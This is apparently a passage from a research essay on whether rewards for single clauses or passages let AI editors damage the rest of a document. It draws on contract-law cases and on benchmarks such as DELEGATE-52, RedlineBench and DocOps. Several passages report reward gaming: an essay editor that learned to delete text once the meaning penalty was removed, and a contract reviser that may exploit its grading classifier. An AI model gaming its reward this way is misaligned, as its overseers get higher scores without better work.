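This fits the worry about local feedback, but it doesn't prove that the feedback caused the problem. GPT-3 was a weak model by later standards and could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. The team also never trained a version on scores for whole books, which would have given them a comparison. At the larger of two model sizes, reinforcement learning from node judgments produced significantly better book summaries than imitation of human-written ones, so the local reward did improve the whole summary, though not enough.

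Judging summaries that covered more of the book didn't clearly help either. The team trained one version on all levels of the tree and another only on a book's first 10 to 13 chunks and the summary that joins them. The two did about equally well, and further training on the full tree made the largest model worse, which the team couldn't explain. Labelers agreed less with one another when the summaries were less coherent, which probably made the training harder.

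Wu and colleagues also describe an alternative they didn't try. Labelers would judge each summary against the whole stretch of the book it covered, using the lower-level summaries as a guide and checking the original text when something looked contradictory. They found this appealing, but their models couldn't read enough text at once. Models that can do so are now common, so cost is the main remaining reason to judge one passage at a time.

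### Metric gains for each edit

Formulas can replace the human judge altogether. Parkar, Marimuthu and colleagues (2026), in *RLDE*, trained a small model to edit essays, mostly by learners of English. At each step it inserts, deletes or replaces up to five tokens in a sentence, or leaves the sentence alone. The reward compares the paragraph just before and just after the edit:

$$R = 0.40\,\Delta_{\text{read}} + 0.35\,\Delta_{\text{fluency}} + 0.25\,\Delta_{\text{grammar}} - 2.0\max(0,\,0.85 - s) - 1.5\max(0,\,0.80 - \ell)$$

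The first three terms are gains in readability (shorter sentences and words score higher), fluency (how well another language model predicts the text) and grammar. The last two are penalties. $s$ measures how similar the paragraph's meaning is before and after the edit. The Sentence-BERT model turns each version into a list of numbers, and $s$ is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. The length ratio $\ell$ is the new length divided by the old.

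Parkar and colleagues then removed the penalty for changing the meaning and trained the model again. The gain in readability rose from 10.1 points to 14.2 because the model had learned to delete text. The edited text was 55% as long as the original, down from 97%, and its similarity to the original fell from 0.93 to 0.62. The share of errors the model corrected fell from 56.2% to 18.5%.

This is close to the experiment needed for the third claim. It compares the damage done by two copies of a model that differ only in their reward, and the copy trained on the narrower reward clearly did more. But that damage was inside the edited paragraph, where anyone reading it could have found it. The experiment didn't count links that broke elsewhere.

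Both penalties also work one edit at a time, so they can miss changes that build up over several edits. The test essays average about 65 tokens per paragraph. Five deletions of five tokens each would remove 38% of such a paragraph, but the length penalty would never apply because no single deletion would shorten the paragraph by more than about 11%. The meaning penalty could miss a gradual change for the same reason.

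The similarity score would be of little use for the three contract edits:

- **Edit A** replaces most of a one-line definition, so $s$ might drop below 0.85. At 0.80 the penalty would be 0.10, which a smoother sentence could earn back. The penalty would also be just as large in an agreement that never used "Losses" again.
- **Edit B** leaves clause 9.2 exactly as it was, so its similarity is a perfect 1. Correcting the pointer from 9.4 to 9.5 would earn next to nothing, because the clause would be no easier to read and no more grammatical.
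- **Edit C** swaps "Losses" for a near-synonym in an otherwise unchanged sentence. The similarity would very probably stay above 0.85, and the penalty would be zero.

A stricter threshold wouldn't fix this, because Sentence-BERT measures roughly whether two texts are about the same thing. The words "damages" and "Losses" are about the same thing, and the problem for a lawyer is that the wording differs.

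Parkar and colleagues do report evidence to the contrary. They ran the finished model on 350 complete essays and measured properties the reward had left out. The similarity between the end of one paragraph and the start of the next rose from 0.548 to 0.665. The share of references to people and things, such as pronouns, that remained clear and grammatical rose from 78.4% to 88.7%. Such references are a kind of link, and editing paragraph by paragraph improved them. Human ratings of coherence across the whole essay also rose, from 2.8 to 4.4 out of 5.

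Two features of the set-up probably helped. The model's input includes a numerical summary of the whole essay, even though the reward covers only one paragraph. The essays are also short, averaging 245 tokens, which is less than many single clauses in a commercial contract. Most errors in a learner's text of that length are confined to a single passage.

### The case for local rewards

Local rewards avoid the work of judging a whole document. There is also an argument that they train better models, even when a judge could easily score the whole document. This argument rests on *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which of many actions caused a good or bad result.

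Suppose a model writes a report with four excellent sections and a poor third section, and a judge gives the whole report a high score. Training then makes every section more likely, including the poor one. This error averages out over enough reports, because the same poor section will sometimes appear alongside weaker sections in reports that score lower, but that may take a great many reports.

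Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Long Horizon*, put this into a formula. When a single score covers the whole document, section $t$ contributes the following to the update of the model's weights:

$$\hat g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\,\big(r_t + R_{-t}\big)$$

The first factor is the direction of change in the weights $\theta$ that makes the model more likely to write section $y_t$, given the text so far $s_t$. The bracket determines the size and sign of the change. It contains the section's own reward $r_t$ and $R_{-t}$, the sum of the rewards for all the other sections. If every section's reward varies equally and independently, a section's own quality accounts for only $1/T$ of the variation in the total, where $T$ is the number of sections. This share is a quarter for a report with four sections and a sixtieth for a contract with 60 clauses.

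The SH-PRM method drops $R_{-t}$ and uses $r_t$ alone. The training data came from 1,378 reports with three to six sections each. For each section, the model reads the query, the outline and the earlier sections, then writes eight candidates. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores each candidate from 0 to 5 on how well it sticks to the section's title, follows from the earlier text and answers the query. The reward is the average of these three scores, and training makes the model more likely to write candidates whose reward is above their group's average.

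Xu and colleagues compared this with training on one score for the full document and with training on one overall score for each section. They tested all three on DeepResearch Bench, which scores long research reports out of 100.

| Model | Before training | One score per document | One score per section | Three scores per section (SH-PRM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.49 | 33.42 | 34.55 | 35.61 |
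| Qwen3-32B | 35.85 | 36.03 | 36.48 | 38.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.09 | 27.60 | 29.55 | 31.16 |

SH-PRM did best every time. Training on document scores barely improved the largest model, and at the smallest scale tested, it collapsed after about 80 steps when there was no penalty for drift.

Only part of the advantage comes from scoring locally. For Qwen3-32B, moving from one score per document to one score per section added only 0.45 points, and switching to three more specific questions added the other 2.36. For the two smaller models, each change contributed about half of the gain. The document judge may also have been a weak baseline, because it was prompted to rate a "generated report section" for usability, relevance and fluency, which is a strange way to assess a complete report.

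A cleaner comparison used Qwen3-8B and the same three questions in both versions. One version credited every section with the sum of the section scores, and the other credited each section with its own score. The second scored 35.61 on this benchmark and the first scored 34.16, so the argument about credit seems to be right.

Human readers noticed a smaller difference. Three annotators ranked the reports for 100 queries and preferred those from SH-PRM to those from training on document scores in 56% of comparisons.

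### What dropping the other rewards assumes

The term that SH-PRM removes contains two different things:

$$R_{-t} = \underbrace{\sum_{k<t} r_k}_{\text{earlier sections}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k>t} r_k}_{\text{later sections}}$$

The earlier sections are finished when the model writes section $t$, so nothing it writes there can change their rewards. Those rewards add only noise that averages out to zero, so removing them from the sum loses no information about section $t$. But the model reads section $t$ before writing the later sections, so their quality may suffer if section $t$ defines a term badly or promises an analysis that never comes. Their rewards then carry information about section $t$, mixed with noise, and SH-PRM discards both. This is harmless only if later rewards don't depend on what section $t$ says, which amounts to assuming that the term omitted by a local reward is zero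 in the forward direction.

A standard compromise in reinforcement learning is to score each action only by the rewards that come after it. Xu and colleagues don't compare their method with this. Their training set-up couldn't have shown its effect anyway, because the earlier sections in each example came from a finished reference report. The model's own section was scored and then set aside, so no later section was built on it.

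They do have a reply, which is that the question about coherence brings the links into the local reward. For text written from front to back, this is a better answer than it may look. If the judge charges each link to whichever of its two sections comes later, then the section rewards add up to

$$\sum_j \Big( u_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} c_{ij}(x_i,x_j) \Big) = Q(D)$$

which is the whole quality of the document, at least as far as pairs go. Every link gets checked once. The blame may land in the wrong place, since a contradiction between sections 2 and 5 counts against section 5 even when section 2 made the mistake. But a model that is still writing can usually adapt section 5 to what section 2 says.

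An editor can't count on that, because the later text already exists and nobody is going to rewrite it. With edit A, clause 1.1 comes first, so a judge who looks only at earlier text has nothing to compare it with and can't see the indemnity in clause 14.3. With edit B, the judge could read "subject to clause 9.4" in the clause just above the new one, but the list of exceptions that has moved comes later. The judge has the best chance of catching edit C, because the definition of "Losses" comes before clause 14.3 and an attentive judge might object to "damages". But the judge is told to check only whether the logic is smooth and the transition natural, and edit C passes both tests.

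The benchmarks also probably wouldn't detect a broken link. DeepResearch Bench scores completeness, insight, instruction following and readability, and the second benchmark, WritingBench, tests how well a model follows instructions for different kinds of writing. A report that gave one figure in section 2 and another in section 5 would lose marks only if the judge noticed the mismatch and counted it against, say, readability. In the paper's own side-by-side examples, the better report wins because it has bold headings and bullet points where the other has a dense paragraph. This isn't evidence that SH-PRM breaks links, but the scores would look much the same if it did.

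Some of the paper's other results suggest that context matters even on these benchmarks. When Xu and colleagues removed the coherence question, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 38.84 to 36.04, almost exactly its score when trained on document scores. Removing either of the other questions lowered the score by a similar amount, so the coherence question wasn't uniquely important, but it clearly helped, and it is the only one that covers text outside the section. Segment size also mattered. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 34.26 with two segments to 36.95 with six, then dropped to 33.20 with eight and 33.58 with ten. Xu and colleagues suggest that dividing a document too finely can damage its coherence. Scoring each clause of a 60-clause contract separately would divide the document far more finely than anything they tried.

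Long documents therefore make both problems worse. The more clauses there are, the less we can learn about any one of them from a single score for the whole, and the more links a score for one clause can miss. One way around this is to give the model something smaller that still represents the whole. *OUTLINEFORGE* (Bao, He and Yang, 2026) has a model write scientific papers by editing an outline of the complete paper, step by step. One of its objectives equals 1 only if every work cited in the finished paper appears in the list of references provided. Checking this takes little compute and covers every citation, but edit B would still pass the equivalent rule for a contract.

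## Damage in contracts when clauses are revised separately

Broken links between contract clauses are unusually well documented, because people sue over them and judges explain what went wrong. The cases below show what this kind of damage can cost. They can't show how often AI systems cause it, because human lawyers wrote the contracts.

### Wrong pointers and stranded exceptions

In 2017 Kevin Swehla agreed to buy a house in Minnesota and then learned that its joists might be giving off formaldehyde. He sued the manufacturer, Weyerhaeuser, before the sale closed. Section 13 of his purchase agreement covered disputes that arose before closing and sent them to court. Section 14 sent later disputes to arbitration, a private process that replaces a trial. But section 13 also required "the procedures under this Section 14", and Weyerhaeuser argued that Swehla therefore had to arbitrate.

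Judge Nelson (2019), in *Esanbock v. Weyerhaeuser Co*, rejected the argument. She agreed with a magistrate judge that someone had deleted an earlier section, which shifted the later ones up by one, without updating the cross-references. Lowering each cross-reference by one made the whole agreement coherent.

This is edit B with a deletion instead of an insertion. Section 14 existed, so a search for references to missing sections would have found nothing wrong with section 13. Swehla kept his right to go to court, but the dispute over one digit lasted from March 2018 into 2019.

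An exception can also lose its connection to the rule it limits. West's *The Perils of the Busted Cross-Reference* describes a stock sale agreement that made indemnification the only remedy for a breach, "Subject to Section 10.12", but had no section 10.12. Section 9.12 entitled each party to an injunction, a court order to stop a breach, and the plaintiffs wanted one. In *Labyrinth, Inc. v. Urich* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2024), Vice Chancellor Zurn thought the parties had probably meant 9.12, but she wouldn't settle the point without more evidence, so it had to go to trial.

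West suggests replacing a deleted section with "[intentionally deleted]", so that later sections keep their numbers, and including the clause's title in every cross-reference. If clause 9.2 in the services agreement read "subject to clause 9.4 (Exceptions)", edit B would leave a visible mismatch between that title and the notice clause, and a court would have good evidence of what the parties meant. But somebody would still have to read both clauses to notice the mismatch.

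### Definitions that change the price

Definitions can change the amount owed by far more. Landmark Chambers' *Correcting mistakes in rent review clauses* describes a 2013 lease of 15 acres for a solar farm, with a rent that rose every year based on an index of retail prices. The formula multiplied the previous year's rent by the growth in the index since a base date, which was defined as the start of the lease. Each review therefore added all the inflation since the start to a rent that already included most of it.

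The starting rent was £15,000. If prices rise by a steady fraction $g$ each year, the literal formula gives this rent after 24 annual reviews:

$$15{,}000 \times (1+g)^{1+2+\dots+24} = 15{,}000 \times (1+g)^{300}$$

If the formula had used the previous year's index, the exponent would have been 24. At inflation of just under 2.9%, the rent is about £76 million a year if the formula is read literally and just under £30,000 if it is read sensibly. Both match the figures that Macfarlanes' *Disastrous rent review clauses* gives for the end of the lease. The Court of Appeal corrected the definition in 2021, so that each review starts from the previous year's index.

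Each half of that rent formula would be correct with a matching counterpart, either last year's rent with last year's index or the original rent with the original index. The damage comes entirely from the mismatch between the two halves, which is the $c$ term in the earlier formula.

Courts don't always correct alleged drafting mistakes. Estates Gazette's *Elmfield Road Ltd v Trillium Prime Property GP Ltd* reports a dispute over a lease that calculated a new rent from "the Initial Rent", which was £1.2 million. The tenant argued that the drafter had meant the £965,000 rent under an older lease. The court enforced the lease as written, so the new rent was £1,595,236 instead of about £1,283,000.

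An edit can also delete the definition of a term that other clauses still use. Suppose clause 1.1 of the services agreement defines "Losses" as direct losses, and someone deletes it because the meaning seems obvious. Clause 14.3 still covers "Losses", but nothing limits them to direct losses any more.

### Conflicts, and deals that stop making sense

Two clauses can contradict each other even if each is normal on its own. Suppose an edit to clause 14.3 gives the customer 60 days to report an indemnity claim, while clause 9.3 still requires notice of any claim within 30 days. The contract then leaves unclear whether a customer who reports on day 45 has a valid claim.

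Damage to the deal as a whole is harder to identify. If the supplier set a low price because of the £1 million cap, and an edit raised the cap to £10 million, every clause would still be valid but the price would be far too low.

Still, the rest of a contract often shows what a clause should be. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) hid one clause in each of 119 recent contracts and tested whether six models could pick out the original. They were right 87% of the time, and all six were right on 87 of the 119 contracts. This suggests that a judge who reads the whole agreement has something to check an edit against, even when the edit breaks no stated link. The models did best, at 93.6%, when the hidden clause matched the usual market or legal default. They must have done worse on unusual terms, which are often the ones the parties fought over.

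### Which mistakes a court will correct

*Correction by Construction* (2023) explains that English courts can set aside a contract's literal wording when both the mistake and the correct wording are clear. Edit B would probably pass this test, because it is odd to make the liability cap subject to a notice clause, and the list of exceptions is in the next clause.

Edits A and C probably wouldn't pass. A customer might well have negotiated a wider definition of "Losses", and "damages" is an ordinary word in an indemnity, so neither looks like a mistake. It may be harder to persuade a court that a change was unintended the more professional it looks.

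Some expensive mistakes are visible in a single sentence, and a careful judge of single edits could have caught the one in the pension plan that Verizon later ran. Adams Drafting's *Don’t Count on the Courts to Fix Your Mistakes* recounts that an in-house lawyer inserted a phrase about a multiplier in the middle of a sentence and forgot to delete the same phrase at the end. The text then implied that the multiplier applied twice. On that reading, one former employee's opening balance would have been $638,498 instead of $240,127, according to Courthouse News. The courts corrected the plan because its drafting history and the company's conduct proved the error, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Young v. Verizon Bell Atlantic Cash Balance Plan* (2010).

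### A contract reviser trained on clause scores

Researchers have trained at least one contract reviser on scores for single clauses. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Topollai, Dimlioglu et al., 2025) describes the system, a proof of concept from New York University and the utility company Con Edison. It checks clauses revised during a negotiation, flags revisions the company would probably reject, and has a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrite them.

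The reviser's prompt contains the flagged revision, examples of past revisions and related clauses from the same contract. The system can find the related clauses from experts' labels for the company's templates. Alternatively, a language model lists each clause's key terms and its references to other clauses, and another model compares every pair of clauses and keeps the pairs that are similar enough. The prompt instructs the reviser to "incorporate their meaning and constraints when rewriting". For edit C, the prompt could well include the definition of "Losses".

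The reward depends only on the revised clause, not on the clauses related to it. A classifier converts the revised clause into a list of numbers and estimates the probability that the revision is acceptable, and that probability is the reward. The reviser has the information it needs to respect a link between clauses, but it is rewarded for doing so only if that also makes the revised clause look more acceptable.

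The classifier was trained on about 27,000 synthetic revisions, which a language model wrote by imitating a much smaller set of real ones. Most of the real ones came from 20 negotiated contracts. The team assumed that a provision was unacceptable if the negotiators edited it, and acceptable if it differed from the template and they left it unchanged. The negotiators may have considered the rest of the contract, so the labels may reflect some links between clauses. But a classifier that is given one clause at a time can learn only which wording negotiators tend to edit.

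The classifier was right on 84.7% of 430 real revisions. Calling every revision acceptable would have been right on 67%. Training raised the share of rewritten clauses that passed the classifier from 67.5% to 81.9% with five past examples in the prompt, and from 59.1% to 80.8% with one.

The same classifier supplied both the reward and the final grade. The gain therefore shows that the model learned to get higher scores from the classifier, but we can't tell how much of the gain came from better clauses rather than from exploiting the classifier's mistakes. Topollai and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier is imperfect and call it a practical proxy. They leave the final decision on high-stakes clauses to lawyers, who could catch some of the damage, but the lawyers' corrections don't affect the reward.

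### A judge with the whole contract and a narrow question

A judge that has the complete contract can still miss the damage. *RCBSF* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides revision among three agents. A leader reads the contract and lists its risks, giving each a location, a quotation as evidence and a suggested fix. A reviser then rewrites the contract, and a verifier checks the result and sends it back if a risk remains. All three run on the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Chat. Their feedback changes the prompts, not the model's weights, so the experiment is evidence about what a score can detect rather than about the effects of training.

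The main measure is the risk resolution rate. GPT-5 checks whether the full revised contract resolves each risk on a prepared list, one risk at a time. Each resolved risk counts in proportion to GPT-5's confidence. RCBSF scored 84.21%, compared with 79.56% for a single agent that repeatedly criticised and revised its own work, and 70.81% for a plain request to revise.

The prepared list is the weak point because it contains 8 to 12 risks in the *original* contract and so omits damage that the revision introduces. If the reviser limited the indemnity in clause 14.3 to one year's fees, as it does with an unlimited indemnity in one of the paper's case studies, the services agreement would have two caps, one of a year's fees and one of £1 million. GPT-5 would probably mark the indemnity risk as resolved, since its instructions call for verifiable limits such as caps and it isn't asked about clause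 9.2.

A separate quality score has a better chance of catching this. GPT-5 rates the contract for clarity, rigor, balance and professionalism, and top marks for rigor require "precise cross-references" and strong internal consistency. RCBSF's rigor score was 85.66, compared with 70.45 for the plain request. But the rubric allows "minor numbering/formatting issues" in the top band, and the next band mentions incorrect references only if they are frequent. A judge could easily treat edit B's single wrong digit as minor. Rigor has a weight of 0.30 in the overall score, so a ten-point deduction for rigor would lower the total by only three points.

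| Edit | Con Edison classifier | RCBSF risk resolution | RCBSF quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wider "Losses" | Same score whether or not other clauses use the term | Only if it reopens a listed risk | Perhaps, under balance |
| B: clause 9.2 points to the wrong clause | No score, because nobody revised clause 9.2 | Only if it reopens a listed risk | Perhaps, under rigor |
| C: "damages" for "Losses" | Unlikely, because the system struggles with small changes in meaning | Only if it reopens a listed risk | Perhaps, under clarity, which includes consistent terms |

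RCBSF also reports how often the reviser changed a clause that wasn't risky. The rate was 4.23%, rising to 12.47% when the leader didn't give the location of a risk and to 18.68% when it didn't quote evidence. This measure is useful for detecting stray edits, but for edit B the reviser would get a perfect result by leaving clause 9.2 alone, and correcting the pointer could count as an error.

The test contracts were probably too simple to reveal much damage. GPT-5 first condensed each of the 711 contracts into a template of seven standard sections and at most 1,500 words. Xu, Wang and colleagues concede that the clauses in these contracts rarely conflict in complex ways. They also describe the leader missing definitions in much longer documents. One merger agreement excluded pandemics in a definition on page 5, and the closing conditions on page 80 relied on that definition. The leader reported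 that the exclusion was missing, so the reviser added it again. The duplicate did no immediate legal harm, but a later editor who changed only one copy would create a conflict.

### What evaluations of AI redlining grade

Many evaluations of AI contract work still grade one clause at a time. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) tests models on 22 types of clause. *ContractEval* (2025) covers 41 categories of legal risk, but models only identify risky clauses and don't revise them.

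*XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), which introduces a model for Japanese law, uses grading for both single-clause revisions and whole contracts. For contract review, the model suggests a revision to one clause, and a grader compares its answer with a checklist of three to six points. For drafting, the model writes a complete contract from a list of agreed terms, and the grader checks that the contract implements each term consistently. But the whole-contract grading covers only new contracts, which have no existing links between clauses for the model to break.

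Some clause-level tests penalise needless change, which gives indirect protection because smaller edits usually disturb fewer links. In *LLMs for Clause Rectification in German Employment Contracts*, Wardas (2026) had models repair legally invalid clauses while changing as little of the meaning as possible. GPT-5 rewrote clauses far more heavily than DeepSeek-v3.2-exp and Claude Opus 4.1, although its repairs were about as legally effective. Such a penalty would discourage sweeping rewrites, but it would hardly affect edit C, which changes one word.

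RedlineBench, which micro1 built with Crosby, comes closer to real work because it uses complete software contracts that pass back and forth between two sides for four rounds. Lawyers wrote the marking criteria, and three language models vote on whether each revision meets them. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 50.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5 at 47.3%. About a quarter of the criteria concern legal correctness, including whether a revision creates conflicts elsewhere in the contract.

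The criteria are based on the changes that lawyers made in their own versions, so if a model breaks a link that none of the lawyers touched, there may be no criterion for it. The language models that judge the edits also read a text version organised around those edits, so they might overlook damage to an unedited clause.

RedlineBench's figures on edit size are more revealing. The last column below is the average number of edits multiplied by their average length, so it is only a rough estimate of the total text changed.

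| Who edited | Edits per task | Average length (characters) | Text changed per task (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 29.5 | 101 | about 3,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.8 | 464 | about 5,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.6 | 318 | about 6,900 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.1 | 518 | about 7,800 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.0 | 510 | about 13,800 |

All four models changed more text than the lawyers did, and GPT-5.5 changed more than four times as much. RedlineBench doesn't count how often these longer replacements altered a defined term or dropped a reference. GPT-5.5 also had the highest score. The criteria may reward extensive edits, but four models are far too few to establish that, and a model that makes more edits may simply deal with more of the issues lawyers care about.

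The *ContractScrub* benchmark does test for broken links, but only in contracts that people wrote. Models search complete contracts for errors that experienced lawyers planted, such as misused defined terms and incorrect references. The benchmark contains 3,014 items across 44 contracts, according to *Thomson* (2026). In the original tests, only one model found more than 60% of the errors, averaged across categories. Running a similar search on contracts before and after an AI system revises them would count the damage directly.

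No published study appears to measure whether training on clause scores damages the rest of a contract. The Con Edison project came closest, because it compared a reviser before and after such training, but it graded both versions only with the classifier. Nobody counted the wrong references, misused terms or new conflicts that either version left in the contracts.

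## Damage that builds up over many edits to professional documents

Researchers have measured the damage AI systems do to other professional documents, from accounting ledgers to slide decks. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested what happens when a user repeatedly hands a document to a model without checking the result. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, which Microsoft Research released in April 2026, covers 52 professional domains, including recipes, subtitles, crystallography, sheet music and Python code.

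### How a round trip measures damage

Grading an edit to a ledger takes a lot of work, because an expert normally has to write out the correct result first. DELEGATE-52 avoids this with a *round trip*, which is an edit followed by an instruction to undo it. One of its documents is the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. The model splits the ledger into separate files by expense category. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger, so any difference in content counts as damage.

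Round trips can also form a chain, because each one should end where it began. The main experiment used ten in a row, or 20 interactions, and each started from whatever the previous one had left behind. The reconstruction score after $k$ interactions compares the result with the original document $s$:

$$\mathrm{RS@}k = \mathrm{sim}(s, \hat{s}_{k/2})$$

Here $\hat{s}_{k/2}$ is the document after $k/2$ round trips, and $\mathrm{sim}$ runs from 0 to 1, although the results below are percentages.

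Each domain has its own program for calculating the similarity. A *parser* turns each text into a structured list, and the program compares the two lists. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each make up 40% of the score, and the tips make up 20%. Rewriting 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg doesn't change the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it. The researchers tested these programs by deleting parts of documents. Removing 3 of 10 blocks, for example, had to lower the score to 0.7 or less.

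The benchmark contains 310 work environments. Each has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, 5 to 10 reversible tasks, and some related files that the model doesn't need. When an environment ran out of tasks, the researchers repeated them in a new order.

### What remained after 20 interactions

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. The best three lost 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 was 50%. The table shows six of the models. A severe failure is a single round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points.

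| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a severe failure by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored about the same after one round trip, but after 20 interactions Kimi K2.5 was 16 points ahead. Extrapolating from the first round trip would not have predicted this gap. If every round trip had preserved the same share of the document as the first, GPT 5 would have finished at about 41 and Kimi K2.5 at about 39. Both scored higher than that, Kimi K2.5 by a much larger margin.

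Repeated tasks probably explain part of the slowdown. In a side experiment, GPT 5.4 finished ten round trips at 66.9 when the tasks varied and at 87.1 when it repeated a single task. Each new kind of edit seems to introduce its own errors, so a test that uses one kind of edit can badly underestimate the damage in a real project.

Most of the damage came in sudden drops. Laban and colleagues attribute about 80% of it to severe failures, and their figures for individual models range from 81% to 97%. A model would often reconstruct a document almost perfectly for several rounds and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in a single round.

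Reviewers who judge edits one at a time can miss severe failures that happen later. GPT 5.4 had a severe failure in the first round trip in 13.9% of runs, so a reviewer who checked only that round trip would have seen none in about 86% of runs. By the tenth round trip, 55% of runs had had at least one. If the failures had been independent, the figure would have been 78%, so they probably cluster in certain documents and tasks.

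Stronger models also do damage that is harder to notice. Deleted content made up 70–73% of the loss in the two weakest models but only 22–27% in the two Claude 4.6 models, where the rest was content that was still present but wrong. A reader is more likely to notice that half the entries in a ledger are missing than that an amount is wrong.

### Longer documents and wider edits

Document length mattered more as the edits accumulated. Laban and colleagues gave GPT 5.4 the same instructions for documents of about 1,000 to 10,000 tokens in five domains. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by 0.7 points after two interactions and by 3.6 points after 20. The final score was 91.4 for the shortest documents and 59.9 for the longest. Many commercial contracts are longer than 10,000 tokens, but the experiment didn't test whether the trend continues at the same rate.

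Irrelevant files had a similar delayed effect. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions and by 6.3 points after 20.

Edits that restructured a whole document, such as splitting and merging files or sorting entries into categories, were harder than local ones, such as changing strings of text. This would make sense if models struggle to keep track of many parts at once. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from GPT 5.2 alone and the strongest of these correlations with scores, −0.08 for splitting and merging, accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Laban and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

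All four models tested with a basic harness for reading files, writing files and running Python code did worse with it than without it, by 6 points on average after 20 interactions. GPT 5.4 lost only 3 points. The tools let a model search and replace instead of writing out the whole document again, but GPT 5.4 still wrote out files by hand in about half of its edits.

### A model judge compared with the parsers

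Writing 52 parsers takes a lot of work, so Laban and colleagues checked whether a general-purpose judge could replace them. They asked GPT 5.4 to rate, from 0 to 100, how closely a sample of 9,851 reconstructed documents matched the originals in meaning, and compared its ratings with the parsers' scores. The rank correlation was 0.634, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

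Some of that agreement came from easy cases, such as almost empty files, which any judge can recognize as bad copies. On the harder cases, where the reconstruction was within 20% of the original's length, the correlation fell to 0.474. Simple measures of overlapping text reached about 0.40. Model judges tended to give high ratings to documents that looked similar to the original but contained serious errors.

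The judge compared whole documents, so these mistakes didn't come from seeing only one passage. But the comparison assumes the parsers are correct, and their weights are partly a matter of opinion. For example, a cook who cared more about a recipe's tips than its steps would also disagree with the recipe parser.

### What the reconstruction score leaves out

Round trips can miss broken cross-references. In a round trip based on edit B, the model would insert a new clause 9.3 into the services agreement, renumber the later clauses, and then reverse both steps. If it never updates the reference to clause 9.4 in clause 9.2, that reference is wrong after the insertion but right again after the reversal, so the model gets a perfect score. A more careful model would change the reference to 9.5, and would then lose points if it forgot to change it back.

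Laban and colleagues assume that an error in the first step will rarely cancel out in the second. That is reasonable for random slips, but not for an update that a model neglects in both steps, because the two omissions can cancel out. DELEGATE-52 therefore measures how much content survives, but it could undercount broken links. The score also doesn't separate damage inside the passage that the model was asked to change from damage elsewhere. That distinction may mean little for many of the tasks, because they reorganise the whole document.

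An edit that skips some or all of the instruction can also raise the score, because it is easier to undo. In a sample of 12,409 steps, models attempted at least part of the instruction in 94% of steps, but did only part of it in about one in six. Performance on the full tasks may therefore be somewhat worse than the scores suggest.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* later set out the limits of the researchers' claims. They describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of work with little human checking between steps. Their measure of corruption doesn't cover task completion or user satisfaction, and they warn against treating the basic harness as typical of commercial systems. They put the loss at roughly 19–34% for strong models in general and less than 1% for Python.

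They also argue that commercial systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialised tools, but give no figures. In *RevGuard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested one such safeguard, a program that sets in advance what an edit may change. It blocked every fault they planted in small edits to LaTeX documents.

### Office files with working parts

Office files have links that a reader can't see on the page. A total in a spreadsheet may be a formula that draws on 40 other cells, or it may be a number that somebody typed. The two look identical until one of the 40 cells changes and only the formula updates.

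*DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark that tests for this kind of difference. Its 210 tasks use Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files and range from a single edit to jobs that combine several documents. Each task comes with a verifier, a program that opens the finished file and checks its structure, its required text and whether specified parts outside the edit are still intact. The verifier would reject the typed number if the task called for a formula.

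The best pass rate, 67.1%, came from GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with written guidance for each file type. With a fixed set of document tools instead of Codex, the same model passed only 13.8% of the tasks. This difference supports Microsoft's warning about drawing conclusions from one basic set-up.

On average across the harnesses, GPT-5.5 passed 72.5% of the single-edit tasks but only 23.7% of those that combined several documents. Some of this drop would occur even without damage between parts, because a task passes only if everything in it is right. Four unrelated edits, each with a 72.5% chance of success, would all succeed only 28% of the time.

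Across all models and harnesses, Excel had the highest pass rate of the four formats on single edits. On longer jobs within one document it had the lowest, at 5.8%, compared with 23.3% for PDFs. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that spreadsheet cells depend on one another, while PDF pages are mostly separate. These results are what one would expect if links caused much of the damage, although Excel and PDF files also differ in other ways.

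The verifier was fairly accurate. A doctoral student inspected 128 of its decisions and agreed with 122. Of the other six, three were wrong passes and three were wrong failures. The researchers also damaged 36 correct files in five ways each, and the verifier detected 174 of the 180 faults. In one of the wrong passes, an agent had put the slides of a presentation in the right order but had also changed the dimensions of every slide. The verifier missed this because it checks only the protected parts that somebody has listed, and nobody had listed slide dimensions.

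Jiang and colleagues sort the failures into three groups:

- **Losing track of the document.** An agent edits the pages of a PDF, but the final file still contains a page that is out of date or in the wrong place.
- **Accepting a plausible result without checking how it works.** A spreadsheet cell contains a sensible number where there should be a formula. This was the most common kind of failure.
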